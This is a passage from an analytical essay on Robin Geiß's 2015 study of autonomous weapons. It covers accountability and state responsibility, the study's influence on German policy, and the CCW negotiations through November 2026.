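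Human Rights Watch found obstacles to command responsibility beyond the one Geiß had named. The doctrine presupposes that a subordinate committed a crime, and a machine without intent cannot commit one. A commander cannot punish a robot, and may be unable to stop it if it acts too fast or loses its communications link. If one robot mistakes a farmer for a fighter, it is also unclear whether its commander has notice about that robot only or about every robot with the same software. Until someone has notice, the robot could repeat the unlawful act without anyone being criminally responsible. When a soldier commits a crime that his commander could not have foreseen, a court can at least convict the soldier.

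An obvious reply is that blameless accidents happen with ordinary weapons too. If a bomb's guidance fails and it lands on a clinic, usually nobody goes to prison, and few people would call that a gap in the law. Human Rights Watch's answer depends on treating the robot as more like a soldier than a bomb, because it chooses the target. According to *Warfare* (2026), the argument is weaker where a human operator decided to use the weapon, since that person is a better candidate for blame than the tool. It is strongest where the machine acts unpredictably and blaming the operator would seem unfair. Ethik und Militär's *Humanity in War* also mentions the danger of punishing users who had little influence on the outcome.

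Human Rights Watch found civil lawsuits no more promising. It examined mainly American law, reasoning that victims who fail in such a claimant-friendly system are unlikely to succeed elsewhere. The US government is generally immune from suits over combat, events abroad and policy choices, which probably include the choice of a weapon. Contractors share much of this protection. After the warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, American courts rejected claims by the passengers' heirs, and the maker of the air-defence system was immune too.

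The aftermath of that case also shows how state responsibility can lead to compensation for victims. Iran took the United States to the International Court of Justice, and in 1996 the United States agreed to pay 61.8 million dollars for the Iranian victims, without admitting liability. The families got money through their government that they could not get in court, but it took eight years and no one was found guilty.

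Human Rights Watch considered a no-fault scheme, like those that compensate people injured by vaccines, and rejected it as a substitute for accountability. Compensation does not condemn anyone, and the organisation also wanted deterrence and retribution. It quoted the Nuremberg tribunal's remark that crimes against international law "are committed by men, not by abstract entities". It also doubted that many governments would accept such a scheme.

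The objection about retribution seems right, and Geiß doesn't answer it in his statement. The objection about deterrence is weaker, because a defence ministry that had to pay for every fire engine its robots hit would have good reason to buy more reliable robots or keep them out of towns. Strict liability would therefore achieve part of what Human Rights Watch wanted, if someone could enforce it.

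### Later work on state responsibility

Geiß returned to the subject in a chapter he wrote in 2017 with the lawyer Henning Lahmann. Geiss and Lahmann (2018), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems*, asked whether these weapons amount to a paradigm shift for international law, given the challenge they pose to accountability, human rights and the law of armed conflict, and whether rules written for humans are suitable for governing machines at all. In Geneva, Geiß had treated state responsibility as a problem that regulation and clarification could solve.

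The idea that states can be responsible before a weapon is used has gained support. In *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence* (2023), Boutin argued that a state incurs responsibility if it fails to ensure that its systems comply with international law while it develops or buys them. She added that a responsible state must stop the wrongful conduct and offer assurances against repetition, as well as pay compensation. If a robot has a software fault, the first two duties could matter more than compensation. Boutin sees state and individual responsibility as complementary, so a state's payment would not excuse a guilty commander. The *Research Handbook on Warfare and Artificial Intelligence*, introduced by Geiß and Lahmann, includes a chapter on due diligence by Antonio Coco and Talita Dias.

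Attribution has proved more contentious than Geiß suggested. According to a 2024 post on Verfassungsblog, Boutin bases attribution on causality, and would not hold the state responsible if a fully autonomous system exceeded its mandate and the causal link was tenuous. The post argues that causality is irrelevant to attribution, and reports that the Italian lawyer Paola Gaeta would attribute even this conduct to the state because a state actor deployed the system. This is essentially Geiß's position, and it seems the better one, because otherwise a state could reduce its responsibility by making its weapons less controllable.

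In *What responsibility do states bear when using weapons based on artificial intelligence?* (2026), Wusuntokewo Francine Zigane, a doctoral researcher at Lille, agrees that whatever a state's armed forces do with artificial intelligence is attributable to that state. Zigane finds attribution harder when a rebel group backed by a foreign government uses the weapons. The International Court of Justice requires the government to have had effective control of the operation, which is very hard to prove when algorithms are opaque. The Yugoslavia tribunal required only overall control, such as helping to organise or plan the group's military actions. This problem does not arise in Geiß's example, in which a soldier deploys her own army's robot.

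Zigane also explains that any state may invoke a violation of the fundamental rules of humanitarian law, even if it suffered no harm itself, because states owe compliance to the whole international community. It may then take lawful measures, such as suspending exports of weapons or components. But she finds that governments rarely want to do so because of alliances, military ties and the arms trade. A family whose own government is weak or allied with the attacker may therefore get no redress.

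*Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) accepts that the acts of a military's autonomous system are attributable to the state, but points out that this settles responsibility only between states. At home, a government could keep perfect records of who authorised a system and never show them to its parliament or the public. The article adds that a commander may authorise a system long before it attacks, and then deny knowing what it would do.

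In 2022 SIPRI observed that everyone agrees humans must remain responsible, but that the policy debate had paid little attention to how this would work in practice. Geiß's statement was an early exception, although he left states to work out the content of the liability rules and duties of care.

### The ban of 2015 and the statement of 2016

The study had called for a ban, yet in April 2016 Geiß told states that deploying autonomous weapons is not unlawful in itself, though it is a high-risk activity in some settings. He thought that people who wanted a ban because of the risks went too far, as did those who would accept any risk that remained after an Article 36 review.

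Most of this apparent change of mind can be explained. Geiß could consistently call a weapon lawful today and support a treaty against it, since a weapon that was already illegal would hardly need one. The ban he criticised in Geneva was based on unpredictability and accidents, whereas the one he had recommended did not depend on accidents because it also rested on human dignity. The recommended ban also covered only fully autonomous lethal weapons, while in Geneva he spoke about autonomous weapons in general and discussed only risk and state responsibility.

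Geiß's 2016 statement and his 2015 study are harder to reconcile on the use of an autonomous robot in a city. In the statement, Geiß would have imposed very heavy duties on the state that deployed it, whereas the study's standard would rule out deploying a lethal and completely autonomous robot there. Some of his precautions would narrow this difference, because a person who monitors the robot in real time and can stop it has regained some control. Having the robot check its target twice before firing would not, because no person would make the decision to kill.

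Geiß still held the principle behind the ban. On 18 April, three days after the Geneva meeting ended, he spoke at NATO headquarters in Brussels. According to the University of Glasgow's *UN Meeting of Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems in Geneva* (2016), he restated the study's rule on critical decisions and now tied the term "critical decisions" to the actual targeting process.

In his published remarks from April 2016, Geiß did not repeat the call for a ban, and he asked for human "control" over life and death, where in the study he had asked for a human's "final decision and control". The shorter wording may just be shorthand. The remarks leave it unclear whether he still considered a treaty ban necessary or would have accepted firm rules on human control and liability instead.

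## Reception and what became of the recommendations, 2015 to 2026

Geiß's university later credited the 2015 study with a considerable effect on German policy. It made this claim in an "impact case study" for the Research Excellence Framework, the 2021 assessment of research at British universities. Impact made up a quarter of the result, and the result determines much of a university's public research funding. Universities write these case studies to show that their research changed something, so they quote the most favourable letters they can get and have little reason to mention that a policy predates the research.

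### Glasgow's case for the study's influence

The University of Glasgow claims that Geiß's work, above all the 2015 study, made human dignity and meaningful human control central to German policy on autonomous weapons. Its main evidence is a letter from a former deputy head of arms control at the German Foreign Office. In the quoted passage, the official says only that Geiß contributed "through his work" to government policy on aspects of a regulatory framework, and mentions neither the study nor dignity. A second letter comes from the FES, which published the study and so is not a disinterested source.

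Glasgow also cites the 2018 coalition agreement, in which the governing parties rejected weapons outside human control. This is weak evidence of the study's influence, because the same parties had made nearly the same promise in 2013, two years before the study. The appeal to dignity was also older. The first article of the German constitution declares human dignity inviolable, and the constitutional court relied on that article in the 2006 hijacked airliner case. The study may well have given officials better arguments for a position they already held.

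The University of Glasgow also describes the study as "the first comprehensive mapping" of the general legal and ethical issues, which is hard to defend. The Geneva Academy, a Swiss centre for humanitarian law and human rights, had published *Autonomous Weapon Systems under International Law*, its Academy Briefing No. 8, in November 2014, eleven months earlier than the study. Human Rights Watch and Heyns had covered both law and ethics before that. It is more plausible that the study was the first such overview with recommendations to the German government, because there was little organised debate in Germany at the time.

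Much of the impact described in Glasgow's document came from Geiß's later work. The chief legal officer of the Red Cross wrote that his contributions had moved the Geneva debates on accountability and risk in new directions, especially on due diligence. Geiß had addressed these subjects in his 2016 statement, which he prepared at the request of the meeting's chairman, Ambassador Biontino. The Foreign Office then had him edit a volume of statements from that meeting, which it distributed to all CCW member states in 2017. He also joined the International Panel on the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons, a group of researchers set up in collaboration with the Foreign Office, and helped it work out what human control would require in practice. The study's documented influence on the Geneva talks therefore came through Geiß's own participation.

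The most concrete result Glasgow reports is a change to the investment rules of Norway's state pension fund, which had about a trillion dollars to invest. In 2019 Geiß briefed a committee that was reviewing the fund's ethical guidelines. According to Glasgow, the fund then prohibited investment in certain deadly autonomous weapons, and a member of its ethics council wrote in a letter that Geiß's research and briefing had "heavily informed" the definition of these weapons. A manufacturer that ignores the rule could lose a very large shareholder, whether or not its own government signs a treaty. However, the letter credits Geiß's research in general and the 2019 briefing, not the 2015 study specifically.

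### How the Böll task force used it

In 2017 the Heinrich Böll Foundation, which is close to the Greens, set up a task force on new military technology. Amoroso, Sauer and three colleagues published its findings in 2018 as *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. Glasgow describes Geiß as a member of the task force, but the five authors call themselves its members and thank him as one of six outside experts who spoke to them at two workshops in Berlin.

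A German report by five authors, which addresses the same question and reaches the same conclusion, cites Geiß's 2015 study once, in a list of six works, for the point that autonomous systems behave unpredictably in open surroundings. The report treats dignity as the fixed point of the whole debate, but bases this on the constitution, the airliner judgment, Heyns and Human Rights Watch. This suggests that Geiß's study was not what made dignity central in Germany, since one would expect such a report to cite it on that point.

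Their recommendations are close to Geiß's all the same, and more exact. They distinguish five levels of human control:

1. A person deliberates about the target before every attack.
2. Software lists possible targets and a person chooses among them.
3. Software selects a target and a person must approve the attack.
4. Software selects a target and a person has a limited time to veto the attack.
5. Software selects the target and attacks without a person.

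Amoroso and colleagues argued that Germany should require at least human approval of each attack by its own forces, and should work for a verifiable international ban on fully autonomous weapons. Requiring approval would settle whether a soldier with a few seconds to press a stop button has made the "final decision", which Geiß's summary leaves open. They think the soldier has not, since the attack goes ahead if the soldier hesitates. They mention the 2003 Iraq war, when an American Patriot battery under this kind of supervision shot down a British Tornado.

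Human approval has its own problems. In a 2004 experiment with controls for Tomahawk missiles, operators either approved the computer's choice or picked from several options. When the computer was wrong, those who only had to approve did significantly worse. People get used to agreeing with a machine that is usually right. An army could therefore formally meet Geiß's demand for a final human decision while the human added very little. The authors knew this and still accepted approval as the minimum. Elsewhere in the report they ask for a person to deliberate before each attack, and they do not really reconcile the two positions.

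They also made an exception that Germany was bound to want, for air-defence guns such as MANTIS, which reportedly fires only with a soldier's approval in routine operation. They would allow such systems if they stay in a fixed position, fire only at munitions, cannot be used against people and can be shut down quickly. They worried about what an army might add later. A system that tracks a mortar shell can calculate where it came from, and software could pass that position to another weapon that fires back at once. The mortar might be in a residential street, fired by remote control, with none of the attackers nearby.

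### Germany's step-by-step approach

Germany adopted the language of human control fairly quickly. In November 2017, Germany and France told the CCW that humans should continue to make the ultimate decisions on lethal force and keep sufficient control over the weapons they use.

However, Germany and France proposed a political declaration, which states can sign without accepting any legal duty. This fell well short of the binding ban that Geiß had recommended. France had said in 2015 that it would not support a ban for the time being. The European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, described the German position as "aimed at pleasing everyone" in *Débat en Allemagne et en Europe sur les « robots tueurs »*. A few months after the joint proposal, Germany's new coalition treaty called for autonomous weapons without human control to be "proscribed around the world". The Greens and the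 Left, then in opposition, criticised the government for avoiding a binding ban in Geneva while promising one at home.

The government defended its step-by-step approach by arguing that a ban can work only if the countries developing the weapons join it, and that those countries would not come to a negotiation that began with a ban. The argument has some merit, since a treaty between Germany, Austria and Mexico would not remove any weapons from Russia or the United States. But this approach lets the least willing states set the pace. Geiß had foreseen the difficulty and advised Germany to look beyond the UN if necessary. Germany shared his aim but did not take that route.

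In April 2018 Germany also told the CCW that an autonomous weapon must be able to learn and develop self-awareness. No weapon had self-awareness, so a ban based on this definition would have covered no existing weapon. It would have exempted MANTIS and Patriot, which was presumably part of its appeal to Germany, but also Harpy and most of the weapons that campaigners feared. Noel Sharkey had made the same criticism of the British definition.

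In March 2019 the German Institute for International and Security Affairs (SWP), which advises the government and parliament, supported the goal of a ban but wanted Germany to say what it meant by human control. SWP's reasoning about dignity in *Preventive Regulation of Autonomous Weapon Systems* is very similar to Geiß's.

Germany's position later moved closer to the study's recommendations. In 2021 a new coalition of Social Democrats, Greens and Free Democrats promised to work internationally to outlaw lethal weapons completely outside human control. The Greens, who had criticised the previous government's caution, now ran the Foreign Office. In 2022 Germany, France and five other European countries proposed that states outlaw lethal weapons operating completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, and regulate other weapons with autonomous functions. The two parts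 of this proposal correspond roughly to Geiß's two recommendations. By then many governments and organisations were proposing some version of the same division, so the resemblance does not show that anyone took it from the study.

### From expert group to drafting mandate

At the end of 2016 the CCW's members replaced their informal meetings with a Group of Governmental Experts, which first met in November 2017. Like the CCW, the group worked by consensus. Its main product in the first years was eleven guiding principles, which the member states endorsed in 2019. Under these principles, humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons, and humans remain responsible for decisions to use them. The principles do not prohibit any weapon or require a person to decide on each attack, so a state could accept all eleven and still develop a weapon that chooses which people to attack, as long as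 an officer was responsible for deploying it.

Governments that wanted more turned to the UN General Assembly, where a majority is enough to pass a resolution. The Assembly called for consultations, which took place in New York in May 2025. Its resolutions can't bind states, but the consultations included countries that don't belong to the CCW and showed how many governments favoured new law. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had asked for a binding treaty by 2026.

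The FES returned to the subject in the same month with *Code and Conflict*, an analysis for its New York office. In it, Minor (2025) argued that a broad group of countries could now negotiate a legal instrument, and that it would reduce risks and protect civilians even if some states stayed out. Geiß had treated essentially the same route as a fallback ten years earlier. Minor called for "legal rules that set standards", which could include regulation as well as prohibition.

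The next decision was left to a CCW conference in Geneva in November 2026. Travers (2026) reported beforehand in *Regulating 'Killer Robots'* that states would deliberate from 16 to 20 November on what could form the basis of an instrument. The talks ran over into Saturday. According to *'Killer robots'* (2026), a Reuters report in The News International, around 100 countries wanted legally binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them.

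On 21 November the conference agreed to start developing international rules. Experts have two years to draw up a text, and states left open whether it will be legally binding ("U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty", The Science Diplomat, November 2026). The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement. A diplomat from a country that supports new law told Reuters that the result was disappointing but "could have been much worse".

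Mills (2026) judged the talks more harshly in *UN Robot Arms Talks Collapse, No Binding Treaty Until 2028*. "Collapse" seems too strong, because the experts now have a mandate to write rules, which the 2014 to 2016 meetings lacked. The rest of the headline is, if anything, too hopeful. Guterres's deadline will pass without a binding treaty, and nobody has agreed that there will be one in 2028 either.

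Eleven years after the study, Germany has sought most of what Geiß recommended, but the CCW has not adopted the ban. Guterres appointed Geiß director of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) in February 2021. According to UNIDIR's profile, *Robin Geiss*, he took up the post that April and still holds it. The University of Glasgow presents the appointment as recognition of his work on autonomous weapons. The UN's notice of the appointment, *Robin Geiss* (2021), describes his field more broadly as peace and security, with a focus on new technologies. The appointment does not show that the UN endorsed the ban he proposed.

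### Whether completely autonomous weapons now exist

Amoroso and colleagues disagreed with Geiß's premise that no completely autonomous weapon existed. They counted the radar-hunting drone Harpy as one, using a definition in line with the US Department of Defense's, and pointed out that the drone cannot tell whether a radar is at a military base or on the roof of a school.

Their other example was Brimstone, an air-launched British anti-tank missile. In one mode, the crew marks a vehicle with a laser and the missile flies to it. In the other, the crew gives the missile an area and a description of what to look for, and it searches the area and attacks armoured vehicles by itself. Whether the missile is autonomous therefore depends on the mode. Brimstone entered service in 2005, so by this definition Geiß's premise was already wrong when he wrote it. The premise holds only if "completely autonomous"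 means something more, such as a machine that moves through an open environment and chooses among many kinds of target.

Fighting since then has produced stronger candidates for autonomous weapons. Mills reports that over 100 countries at the 2026 conference cited AI-powered weapons already in use in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East. However, "AI-powered" is a loose term that could describe a drone that uses artificial intelligence only to navigate, while a person on the ground picks every target.

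With many of the drones in Ukraine, a pilot selects a vehicle on the screen, and software steers the drone over the last stretch when jamming cuts the radio link. This would probably satisfy Geiß, because a person has chosen the target. But New Scientist reported in October 2023 that Ukrainian drones had also found and attacked targets without human assistance, on a small scale. If the report is right, those drones were autonomous weapons by the usual definition and were doing what Geiß wanted a treaty to forbid, at least if there were soldiers in the vehicles they hit.

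In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported that the Israeli army had used a program called Lavender in Gaza to mark people as suspected fighters to bomb. Officers had to approve each name, and one of them said that this took about 20 seconds. The army denied that it used artificial intelligence to identify terrorists and said that its systems were tools for analysts. By the magazine's account, Lavender was not an autonomous weapon, because a person authorised every strike and the army used conventional bombs. A treaty limited to completely autonomous weapons would therefore not have covered it. But an officer who spends 20 seconds on a name is hardly treating the target as a unique individual in the way Geiß had in mind. His broader recommendation, the highest possible human control over every critical decision, fits this case much better than his proposed ban.

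These weapons have also changed what a ban would require of governments. In 2015 its supporters could cite the pre-emptive ban on blinding lasers as a precedent. Now an army that relies on self-guiding drones to get past jamming would have to give up a capability it uses, so the 1997 treaty on anti-personnel mines is the closer precedent. Most countries joined that treaty even though the United States, Russia and China did not. But Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have recently left it because they feared Russia, and the same fear would make them reluctant to renounce autonomous weapons.
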